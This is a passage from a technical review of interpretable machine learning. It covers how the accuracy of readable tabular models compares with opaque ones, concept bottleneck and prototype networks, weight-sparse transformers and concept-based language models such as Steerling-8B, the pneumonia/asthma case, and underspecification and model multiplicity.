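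Symbolic regression did relatively well on small datasets but fell behind as the number of cases grew. Tripling its computing time on ten large datasets made almost no difference. Billa and colleagues suspect that the strict penalty on long formulas was the cause, because the chosen formulas stayed short even when there were enough data to support longer ones.

The comparison also measured how much accuracy trees lose when they are restricted further. GOSDT produced much smaller trees than the ordinary greedy method and predicted almost as well, but took about 100 times as long. It penalized each leaf by at least 0.01. The greedy trees had no such penalty, which may explain why they predicted slightly better.

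Billa and colleagues then tested the methods on data that differed from the training data. In classification, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For example, if 30% of all cases were positive, the test set could contain 60% positives, leaving 20% in the rest of the data. In regression, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest 25%, from the training data and tested the models on those cases. This is particularly hard for a decision tree, because each leaf predicts an average of training outcomes, so no prediction can exceed the highest of them.

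The regression ranking stayed largely the same, with EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest. Decision trees and polynomial regression performed relatively worse, while lasso, a linear method that shrinks weights and sets some to zero, held up better. The classification ranking remained unclear. These results are relative, so a method could keep its rank while losing much of its accuracy.

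Billa and colleagues' results show how the best readable form depends on the dataset. They included no opaque model, so the results don't show how much accuracy an analyst loses by requiring a readable one.

### How far ahead the best opaque models are

Ensembles of trees long performed best on tabular data. In *When Trees Outdo Neural Networks*, they beat deep neural networks even after the researchers had tried 400 configurations of each model. More recently, tabular foundation models such as the TabPFN series have overtaken them on several benchmarks. Such a model is a neural network trained in advance on a large number of datasets, many of them artificial. An analyst gives it cases with known outcomes from a new dataset, along with the cases to predict, and it can predict the rest without being retrained.

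*When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest tabular foundation models, including TabPFN-3.0 and TabICLv2, have a win rate of about 83% on TabBench V2. The company Neuralk AI runs this classification benchmark, which also covers boosted trees and tuned neural networks. Its test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

A win rate doesn't show how large the differences are. The consultancy AIMultiple ran tests and reports the results as ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing would score 50%. Mixed datasets contain both numbers and categories.

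| Datasets | Older method | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Small, numeric | Logistic regression 91.2% | LimiX-2 93.7% |
| Medium, mixed | CatBoost 83.4% | LimiX-2 85.5% |
| Large, numeric | XGBoost 97.0% | LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 99.6% |
| Large, mixed | LightGBM 87.6% | LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5 89.2% |

Logistic regression is the only readable model compared here. On small numeric datasets it scores 2.5 points below LimiX-2, putting 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 6.3%. On mixed datasets its score falls to 77.5%. An additive model with curves might come closer, because logistic regression is one of the most restricted readable forms and gives each numeric feature a straight line.

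Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* leaderboard includes such a model, the EBM. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often each method beats the others. EBMs are rated 1272 and XGBoost 1375, while LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, is about 160 points above EBMs. On the usual Elo scale, XGBoost would beat an EBM in about 64% of comparisons, and LightGBM would do so in about 72%. EBMs still rank just above tuned random forests, which are opaque.

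Codesota's EBM entry is an ensemble of several EBMs. It can still be readable, because the average of several additive models is also additive if the analyst averages the sums of the curves and not the final probabilities. However, it may contain more feature pairs than any single EBM.

Readable models are probably further behind the best opaque ones than they were when Rudin wrote. Boosted trees already beat EBMs more often than not, and in AIMultiple's tests foundation models beat the best boosted trees by 1.6 to 2.6 points. The two results use different scales and datasets, so they can't be added together to estimate the total gap. Kruschel and colleagues tested five opaque methods, but none was a tabular foundation model, so their conclusion may not apply to those models.

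Better opaque models also weaken the existence argument, because Rudin measures the Rashomon set against the accuracy of boosted trees. Suppose boosted trees misclassify 20% of cases and a short rule list misclassifies 20.5%. With a margin of one percentage point, the rule list is near-best. It is no longer near-best when compared with a foundation model that misclassifies only 18%.

A hospital or a court can't determine from these averages how much accuracy it would lose on its own data. The loss may be close to zero on a noisy task such as predicting reoffending, but could be much larger on a task with complicated interactions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with linear models or trees, moving on to additive models, and comparing their performance with that of more complex models.

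Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also suggested forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator would then have to decide how small a difference counts as equal. If a lead of one percentage point exempted an opaque model, the ban might still apply to predicting reoffending, but many of the newest tabular models could be exempt.

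## Restricted forms for images, text and language models

A column in a table means the same thing in every row, but the pixel at a given position may show a wing in one photograph and a branch in the next. The meaning of the fifth word also changes from sentence to sentence. A decision tree that classifies birds from raw pixels can therefore be short and easy to compute by hand, yet a reader may learn nothing about birds from it.

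Additive models also have the same problem with images that they had with the product of two features. If a white pixel counts as +1 and a black one as −1, two neighbouring pixels have an edge between them exactly when their product is −1, so an additive model cannot reliably detect even one edge. A GA2M could, but a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. For text, analysts can use word counts as features, each with a fixed meaning, but counts lose the word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same counts.

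Readable forms can work on sequences if experts first supply meaningful features. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) built a small neural network that detects pupils who exploit an algebra program, for example by guessing. Yes-or-no features describe each step a pupil takes, such as whether an answer resembles the previous one. Earlier researchers had derived these features by having an expert reason aloud about pupils' actions, but nobody has a comparable list of features for the pixels of a photograph. Training pushes the network's weights towards 0 or 1, so each learned pattern reads as a list of features over three consecutive steps.

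Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, explain how a list of concepts can make a model easier to check. Someone who wants to be certain that they understand a model has to compare its output with their own expectation for every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the label, 1,024 comparisons are enough to check the step from concepts to label, but they don't check the step from image to concepts.

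### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here *x* is the image, *g* is a neural network that gives each named concept a score, usually between 0 and 1, and *f* computes the label from these scores alone. In the original version, *f* is a weighted sum. For example, the score for "cardinal" might be 3 × (red wings) + 2 × (crest) − 4 × (webbed feet). If the network gives these concepts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the total is 0.7. A user who can see that the bird has no webbed feet can set the webbed-feet score to 0, which raises the total to 4.3.

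Training needs labels for both the concepts and the final answer. An analyst can fit the two stages separately or jointly. Joint training minimises the error in the final answer plus a multiple of the error in the concepts, so the analyst has to decide how to weigh one error against the other.

Koh and colleagues introduced this form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their tasks was to recognise 200 species of birds using 112 concepts, such as the colour of the wings. Crowdworkers had labelled the photographs, but the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it, even if the wings were out of view. This reduces the noise, but it also rewards a network for recognising the species first and inferring the colour of the wings from it.

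Koh and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the background by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training images, each species always appeared against the same kind of scene, so a network could do well by recognising the scene, but in the test images the scenes no longer matched. A standard network misclassified more than three in five birds, while the concept bottlenecks misclassified about half. A plausible reason is that many species share a concept like black wings, so the network sees it against many backgrounds during training. The concepts clearly helped, but such a high error rate means that the detectors still depended heavily on the background. The bottlenecks also had the advantage of learning from concept labels that the standard network never received.

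Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that the expert knowledge and labour needed to produce those labels have limited the adoption of concept bottlenecks. Some researchers now have language models choose or label the concepts, but Li and Huai object that earlier work of this kind ignored how uncertain such labels are. Using a language model to label concepts also doesn't make a list of them suitable for other tasks; the 112 bird concepts, for example, would be little use for telling whether a bird is ill.

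A concept's score can carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose neither crows nor blackbirds have red wings, but the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.02 for crows and 0.04 for blackbirds. The second stage can then tell the species apart by checking whether the score exceeds 0.03. Someone reading the scores would conclude that both birds lack red wings and wouldn't notice that the "red wings" score had determined the prediction.

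Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), where concept scores predicted labels that the concepts themselves could not determine. Margeloiu and colleagues found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the parts of an image that influence a concept's score often did not match the part of the object that the concept describes.

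Rounding every score to 0 or 1 limits leakage, because seven yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 128 groups, too few for 200 species. Some leakage can remain, since the network can still make errors that happen to reveal the species. Rounding also discards the detector's uncertainty, which is often useful.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, a strict bottleneck loses any information the list doesn't cover. Designers therefore often add a side channel that passes unnamed features to the second stage. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as giving up some fidelity for capability. The more the prediction depends on the side channel, the less the named concepts explain. One remedy, which the paper reports from a concept bottleneck for language models, is to train the side channel against an adversary so that it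 contains as little information about the named concepts as possible. This stops the unnamed features from duplicating the concepts, but they remain unnamed.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and needs no concept labels. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues presented the best-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019).

The network first converts an image into a grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. Every species has several prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell and converts the squared distance *d*² into a similarity:

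log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With ε at 0.0001, an exact match gives a similarity of 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities. During training, the method repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so a user can see which part of the image it came from. An explanation might show the head of the new bird next to the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow.

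The last step is as easy to read as a points score, but it relies on distances between lists of numbers that an opaque network produced. Two image parts that look alike to a person may be far apart in those numbers. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to notice and made the network match a bird's head with a quite different part of another bird. Ordinary image compression could also change the similarities considerably.

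People's judgments of similarity differ from the network's even when nobody has manipulated the images. Kim and colleagues found this gap in *HIVE* (2022) when they asked participants to rate how similar the matched parts looked. Participants also tended to believe a prediction that came with an explanation, even when the prediction was wrong.

The highlighted part can also mislead because each cell in a deep network's final grid depends on a much larger part of the image than the square it corresponds to, sometimes on all of it. A match that appears to concern the head may partly reflect the background. An explanation that the prototype added 2 points because the head looked like a sparrow's head would then be faithful about the points but might not be about the reason.

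### Weight-sparse transformers

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Almost all are transformers, neural networks in which each position in a text can use information from earlier positions. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit depends on many others, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the units at each point in the network to be active at once.

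They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit frozen at its average activity. They call these units and their connections a circuit. At equal performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

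A person can follow every step of the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives over 10. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is good evidence for the interpretation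 because these lists played no part in finding the circuit.

**The circuit may differ from the model.** Searching for a circuit is a form of post-hoc explanation, since the circuit is a reduced copy of the model that made the predictions. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tried the search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can therefore find a circuit for a task that the model was never trained to do.

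In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also gives the right answer. The full model was right 81% of the time on sentences with two people of the same gender. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed his accuracy threshold were almost always wrong on these sentences, so they must have worked differently from the model.

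Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. He froze unused units at zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average values, as OpenAI did. He acknowledges that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits. The OpenAI team found that removing a circuit's units badly damaged the full model's performance, but their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test of faithfulness either.

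**Reading single weights.** An analyst can avoid choosing a task by examining the weights one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text this changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The best rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and the places outside the rule accounted for at most 25%.

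In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed repeated checks on new text, as did 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training thus raises this share considerably, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. The true share could be higher, because the rules covered nearby tokens and couldn't express meanings such as "this phrase refers to a person". The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

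Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same capability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros make that impossible. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software could recover some of the loss, but the OpenAI team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

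The researchers also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many. A note from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train new models as a downside that the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean. They mainly hope to learn about ordinary models. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with translations between its activity and an ordinary model's. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model produced.

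### Language models with named concepts

Other designers leave most of the transformer as it is and make only part of the calculation readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues describe the Backpack model, which gives every word several vectors for its different senses and computes a weighted sum of the vectors of all the words in a text. This resembles an additive model, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights from the whole text. A reader can see how much each sense contributed but not why it got that weight.

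Researchers have also extended concept bottlenecks from images to text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) trained individual units to represent named concepts and reported that the method works on classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Classification has a fixed set of labels, so a designer can choose concepts to suit them, but a model that writes text on any subject needs many more concepts.

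The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label passages with these concepts and applied it to over a trillion tokens. This removes much of the manual labelling that ordinary concept bottlenecks need.

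Steerling-8B inserts a concept module between the transformer and the step that scores possible next tokens. The module contains named concepts and concepts that the model forms without labels, and a residual carries what neither captures. Each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If the score for "Paris" is 3.0 and a concept for French geography contributes 2.1 of it, removing that concept lowers the score to 0.9. If the scores of other tokens stay the same, this divides the odds of "Paris" against any of them by about eight. A user can change the output this way without retraining the model.

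Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to each token on new text. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so people can't necessarily name 84% of what the model uses. A commenter in a forum thread called *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Because the score is an exact sum of contributions, removing one does change the score, which answers part of the objection. But even with an exact sum, a concept may carry more information than its name suggests, as with the red wings.

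The sum also covers only the last step of the model's computation. The concept module holds 4% of the parameters, and most of the rest belong to a transformer that determines which concepts are active. A reader can learn that the French geography concept made "Paris" more likely, but not how the model identified French geography as the topic.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computation. They found that the concepts reduced capability slightly, and that this reduction did not grow with scale. By their measures, larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs adds that Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average,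 but both date from 2023.

The company produced all of these results itself and also devised the measures of interpretability. Independent comparisons use much smaller models. Those in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) have between 4 and 10 million parameters and use 623 concepts. In that paper, a Steerling-style model is 44% larger than the plain language model, so its concept module adds proportionally much more than at eight billion parameters. This fits the claim that the overhead shrinks as models grow.

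Steerling-8B is still far from the frontier. Companies mostly don't publish the sizes of the strongest current models, but DeepSeek reported that its open model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V3 needed about 50 times as much computation as Steerling-8B.

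### Models whose tasks nobody fixes in advance

The designer of a bird classifier knows what the model will predict and can choose the concepts accordingly. Users give a general-purpose language model its tasks after training, so its designer has to decide what should be readable before knowing what those tasks will be.

The gap between constrained and opaque language models may be closing. Until recently, models with named concepts mostly did classification, but one with eight billion parameters can now write text. If the penalty that Madsen and colleagues measured stays fixed as models grow, developers could add concepts to a much larger model with little downside. Weight-sparse models also became more capable and easier to interpret when the OpenAI team increased the total number of weights but kept the number of nonzero weights constant.

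Steerling-8B labels the contributions to its final score with a modest loss in performance, but the rest of its computation remains opaque. Weight-sparse models make the computation itself readable, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and the approach has so far worked only in small models. If an interpretable model is one that lets people read how it computes its predictions, the gap has narrowed very little.

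Interpreting these models also takes a lot of work for each task. The OpenAI researchers spent roughly one working day on each of the three circuits they examined closely. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take one person about 40 years, and most of those tasks would probably be harder than choosing a quotation mark. Automated methods could speed this up, but someone would have to check that their descriptions are faithful. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also think capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

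Even a long list of concepts may lack the one needed to explain a particular answer. Suppose a user asks a model whether two clauses of a contract contradict each other. The list may include contract law but not the specific contradiction between the clauses. The explanation would then show only that contract law contributed to the answer "yes", and the user already knew from the question that contract law was relevant.

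## Why an interpretation is tied to its task and data

The second criticism of interpretable models is that their interpretations hold only for the task and data they came from. Conclusions about the world drawn from a model can be wrong even when the model is easy to read and predicts well on new cases from the same source.

### Medical practice hidden in the records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. With such predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for those outpatients.

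Neural networks were the most accurate models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset they had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. This made no medical sense, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than the others. The rule described the records correctly, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide whom to admit, because the asthma patients' lower risk depended on that treatment.

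Suppose that patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death in intensive care but would have a 20% risk at home, while other patients have an 11% risk under their usual care. A model fitted to the records correctly predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and an 11% risk for the others. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home only the patients with asthma, and 20% of them die.

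The model estimates the risk of death under the care that patients in the records received, but the admission decision depends on the risk of death at home. More records of the same kind would hardly help, because hospitals rarely sent such patients home. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the right data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold intensive care from some patients with asthma. He adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Patients who come in early might do somewhat better even at home, so part of the pattern could be a real advantage, but the model doesn't show how large that part is.

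The same model needs no correction for other purposes. A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model good for insurers. The conclusion that patients with asthma have a lower risk is therefore useful to an insurer but harmful when a doctor uses it to decide whom to admit, even though both have read the model correctly.

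The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, such as leaving out the asthma feature or training without patients who had asthma. But they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

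### Finding and editing the asthma term

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model has 46 terms for single features and 10 for pairs of features. Its ROC-AUC of 0.857 was slightly higher than that of random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

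Defenders of interpretable models can cite this case. The pattern was in the data, so an opaque model would not have avoided it, and people found it only because they could read the rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from a conference of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), adds that the neural network of the 1990s had probably also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew this because the rule-based system had no rules about either condition. People can therefore find problems in one model by reading another, but only if both contain the same patterns.

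Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and analysts redraw the curves of an additive model. Working with a physician, they removed the effect of asthma from a model of the same pneumonia data, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. They call this edit conservative because the risk should arguably be above average. In the example above, the edit would raise the predicted risk from 5% to about 11%. That would prevent the hospital from sending these patients home, but it is still far below the 20% risk they would face there. Setting the effect to zero is safer than using the value from the records, but it doesn't give an estimate of the risk at home.

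An accuracy test on the old records cannot confirm that an edit is an improvement, because these records reflect the old care. The pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for people 20 years younger, perhaps because there were so few of them. The physicians feared this would deprive very old patients of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. On a random sample of 5,000 training cases, overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more of the 28 patients affected. A harmful edit could have had the same effect on accuracy, so the team had to rely on medical judgement.

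*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another way to repair the model, by adding a feature highly correlated with asthma and refitting. Such a feature could record how soon treatment began. The refitted asthma term would probably raise the predicted risk, although nothing about asthma itself has changed. Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that adding or removing features and refitting would change the curves of correlated features, so they say nobody should read the curves as causal.

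Medical practice affects other terms of the pneumonia model. The model assigns a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen was not measured, apparently because doctors don't order this test for patients who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, a missing value would no longer be a sign of health. Heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which means that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal, and no recorded values fall between 40 and 120.

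Finding the asthma problem also required readers who already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. Where medical knowledge is less clear, readers can see a pattern in the model without being able to tell what caused it. For instance, predicted risk jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' insurance or their willingness to seek care, but they can't rule out other features or overfitting. Experts who are wrong may also remove a surprising pattern that is real.

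People who agree about what a model computes can still disagree about whether to edit it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model of loan repayment. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with slightly more. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to make the relationship run in a single direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left the pattern in place, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that anyone could "add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their editing program cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits, although it records every change and lets users undo it.

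### Coefficients that depend on where the data lie

If a model has the wrong form, its interpretation can also change from one dataset to another, even when analysts follow identical practices. Suppose an outcome *y* always equals *x*². One analyst's data has *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another's has it spread evenly between 1 and 2. Both fit a straight line by least squares, so the slope is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*. The slope is 1 for the first analyst and 3 for the second.

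For the first analyst, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. The variance of *x* is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the averages of *x* and *y*, 1/2 and 1/3, so its intercept is −1/6. The same calculation for the second analyst gives a slope of 3 and an intercept of −13/6.

| Range of the data | Best line | R² on that range | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 0.94 | 1.83 |
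| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 13/6 | 0.99 | 3.83 |

The true value at *x* = 2 is 4. On the second analyst's data, the first line has an R² of −0.77, which is worse than always predicting the mean. But each line fits its own analyst's data well, and the mechanism is the same for both. One analyst would report that an extra unit of *x* adds 1 to the outcome, and the other that it adds 3.

Both analysts have read their models correctly. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) accepts that linear models depend heavily on which features an analyst selects, but treats this as a problem with using a model to understand the world, not with understanding the model itself. The distinction preserves the claim that people can understand linear models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much *y* will rise.

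In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) consider all populations in which the average outcome depends on the features in the same way. They state that the coefficients of the best linear model differ between some of these populations if and only if that relationship is nonlinear. If it is linear, every population gives the same coefficients, provided that the features vary enough to determine them. If every case had *x* = 0.5, for example, any line through the average outcome at that point would fit equally well.

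Two studies that use the same features, outcome and type of model can therefore report different coefficients without contradicting each other. Buja and colleagues note that such differences often appear when researchers combine the results of many studies. With one feature, comparing its range in each study is enough to find the cause. With many features, the studies may differ only in how the features occur together, a difference that the usual table of averages does not show.

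The wrong form is hard to notice when the data cover a narrow range. If *x* runs only from 0.4 to 0.5, the best line is never off by more than 0.0017, and ordinary noise would hide the curve. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a coefficient well specified if it would be the same for every distribution of the features, and adds that real models meet this condition only to a degree. An analyst can check for large departures by refitting the model on parts of the data. For the first analyst, the lower half of the data gives a slope of 0.5 and the upper half 1.5, so the line cannot be the true form. But this check cannot detect departures that begin outside the data.

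Additive models have the same weakness when features interact. Take again the drug that helps patients with one variant of a gene and harms patients with the other by the same amount, and suppose doctors give it without regard to the variant. With both features coded as +1 and −1, the best additive model gives the drug a coefficient equal to the average of the variant feature. The coefficient is +0.8 in a region where 90% of patients have the favourable variant and −0.8 in a region where 10% have it. Analysts in the two regions would reach opposite conclusions about the drug, although it works the same way in both.

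A more flexible form removes part of the problem. A GAM can replace the straight line with a curve that follows *x*² closely between 0 and 1, but the data don't determine how the curve continues outside that range. A curve built from trees, as in an EBM, stays flat beyond the last training case and predicts about 1 at *x* = 2, which is even further from the true value than the straight line's prediction. With a flexible form, the training data therefore have to cover the whole region in which people will use the model.

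### Several models that fit equally well

Suppose doctors always prescribe drugs A and B together in equal doses, *a* and *b*, and a patient's blood pressure falls by two points for each unit of A taken with a unit of B. The models 2*a*, 2*b* and *a* + *b* then make identical predictions for every patient in the records, but the first implies that only A works, the second that only B works, and the third that both do. For a patient who takes one unit of A alone, they predict falls of 2, 0 and 1 points.

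The data determine only that the two weights add up to 2, and how they are split depends on the fitting method. A method that penalises the squares of the weights gives *a* + *b*, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². A method that penalises the number of features gives 2*a* or 2*b*, and which of them may depend on the order of the columns. A preference for short models thus produces a definite statement about one drug that the data do not support. A proof that the model is optimal does not justify the statement, because swapping the two drugs gives an equally good model.

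If the two doses occasionally differ, the data can in principle separate the drugs' effects. But when the correlation between the doses is 0.99, the variance of each estimated weight is about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so an analyst would need about 50 times as many patients for the same precision.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a fitting procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that predict about equally well on new cases from the same source. One of their examples is a type of linear model that predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that their effects are hard to separate, so analysts usually group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues fitted 1,000 models of the pressure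 inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants, to data from a mostly British population. The models all predicted about equally well for other British people, but their performance varied far more for non-British people. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so testing the models on British people would have helped little in finding one that works for non-British people.

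They distinguish underspecification from failures like the asthma case, where the records support the harmful pattern. An analyst can detect underspecification by refitting a model with small arbitrary changes and comparing the results. This check would not have exposed the asthma pattern, which appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and the GA2M.

A model can also be underspecified when its form is exactly right. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that data from this period determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.3 with *D* = 5, but also β = 0.15 with *D* = 20. At the peak, about 6% of the population are infected in the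 first case and about 30% in the second. Both parameters have a clear meaning, but a reader who trusted either estimate could be badly wrong. Forecasters therefore use outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. According to *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), equally accurate models of other time series also produce different forecasts.

Equally good models can differ in several ways. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where near-best models make conflicting predictions about the same case, and "explanation multiplicity" for cases where several explanations of the same case seem equally plausible. Predictive multiplicity can be large. Two rule lists that each misclassify 30% of people may make the same errors, or may disagree about as many as 60% of people if their errors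 never overlap.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate model would accept. The lender can show the applicant exactly how its model reached the decision, but this explanation does not justify choosing that model over the other. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that a decision can also depend on which cases were in the training data, even if the fitting procedure stays the same.

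Models can also agree on a decision for different reasons, as 2*a* and 2*b* do for every patient in the records. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and measures it by comparing post-hoc explanations of models that predict the same class. It cautions that a difference between explanations does not prove that the models work differently. An analyst can avoid this uncertainty with readable models by comparing their weights directly, but still has to find out which weights describe the world correctly.

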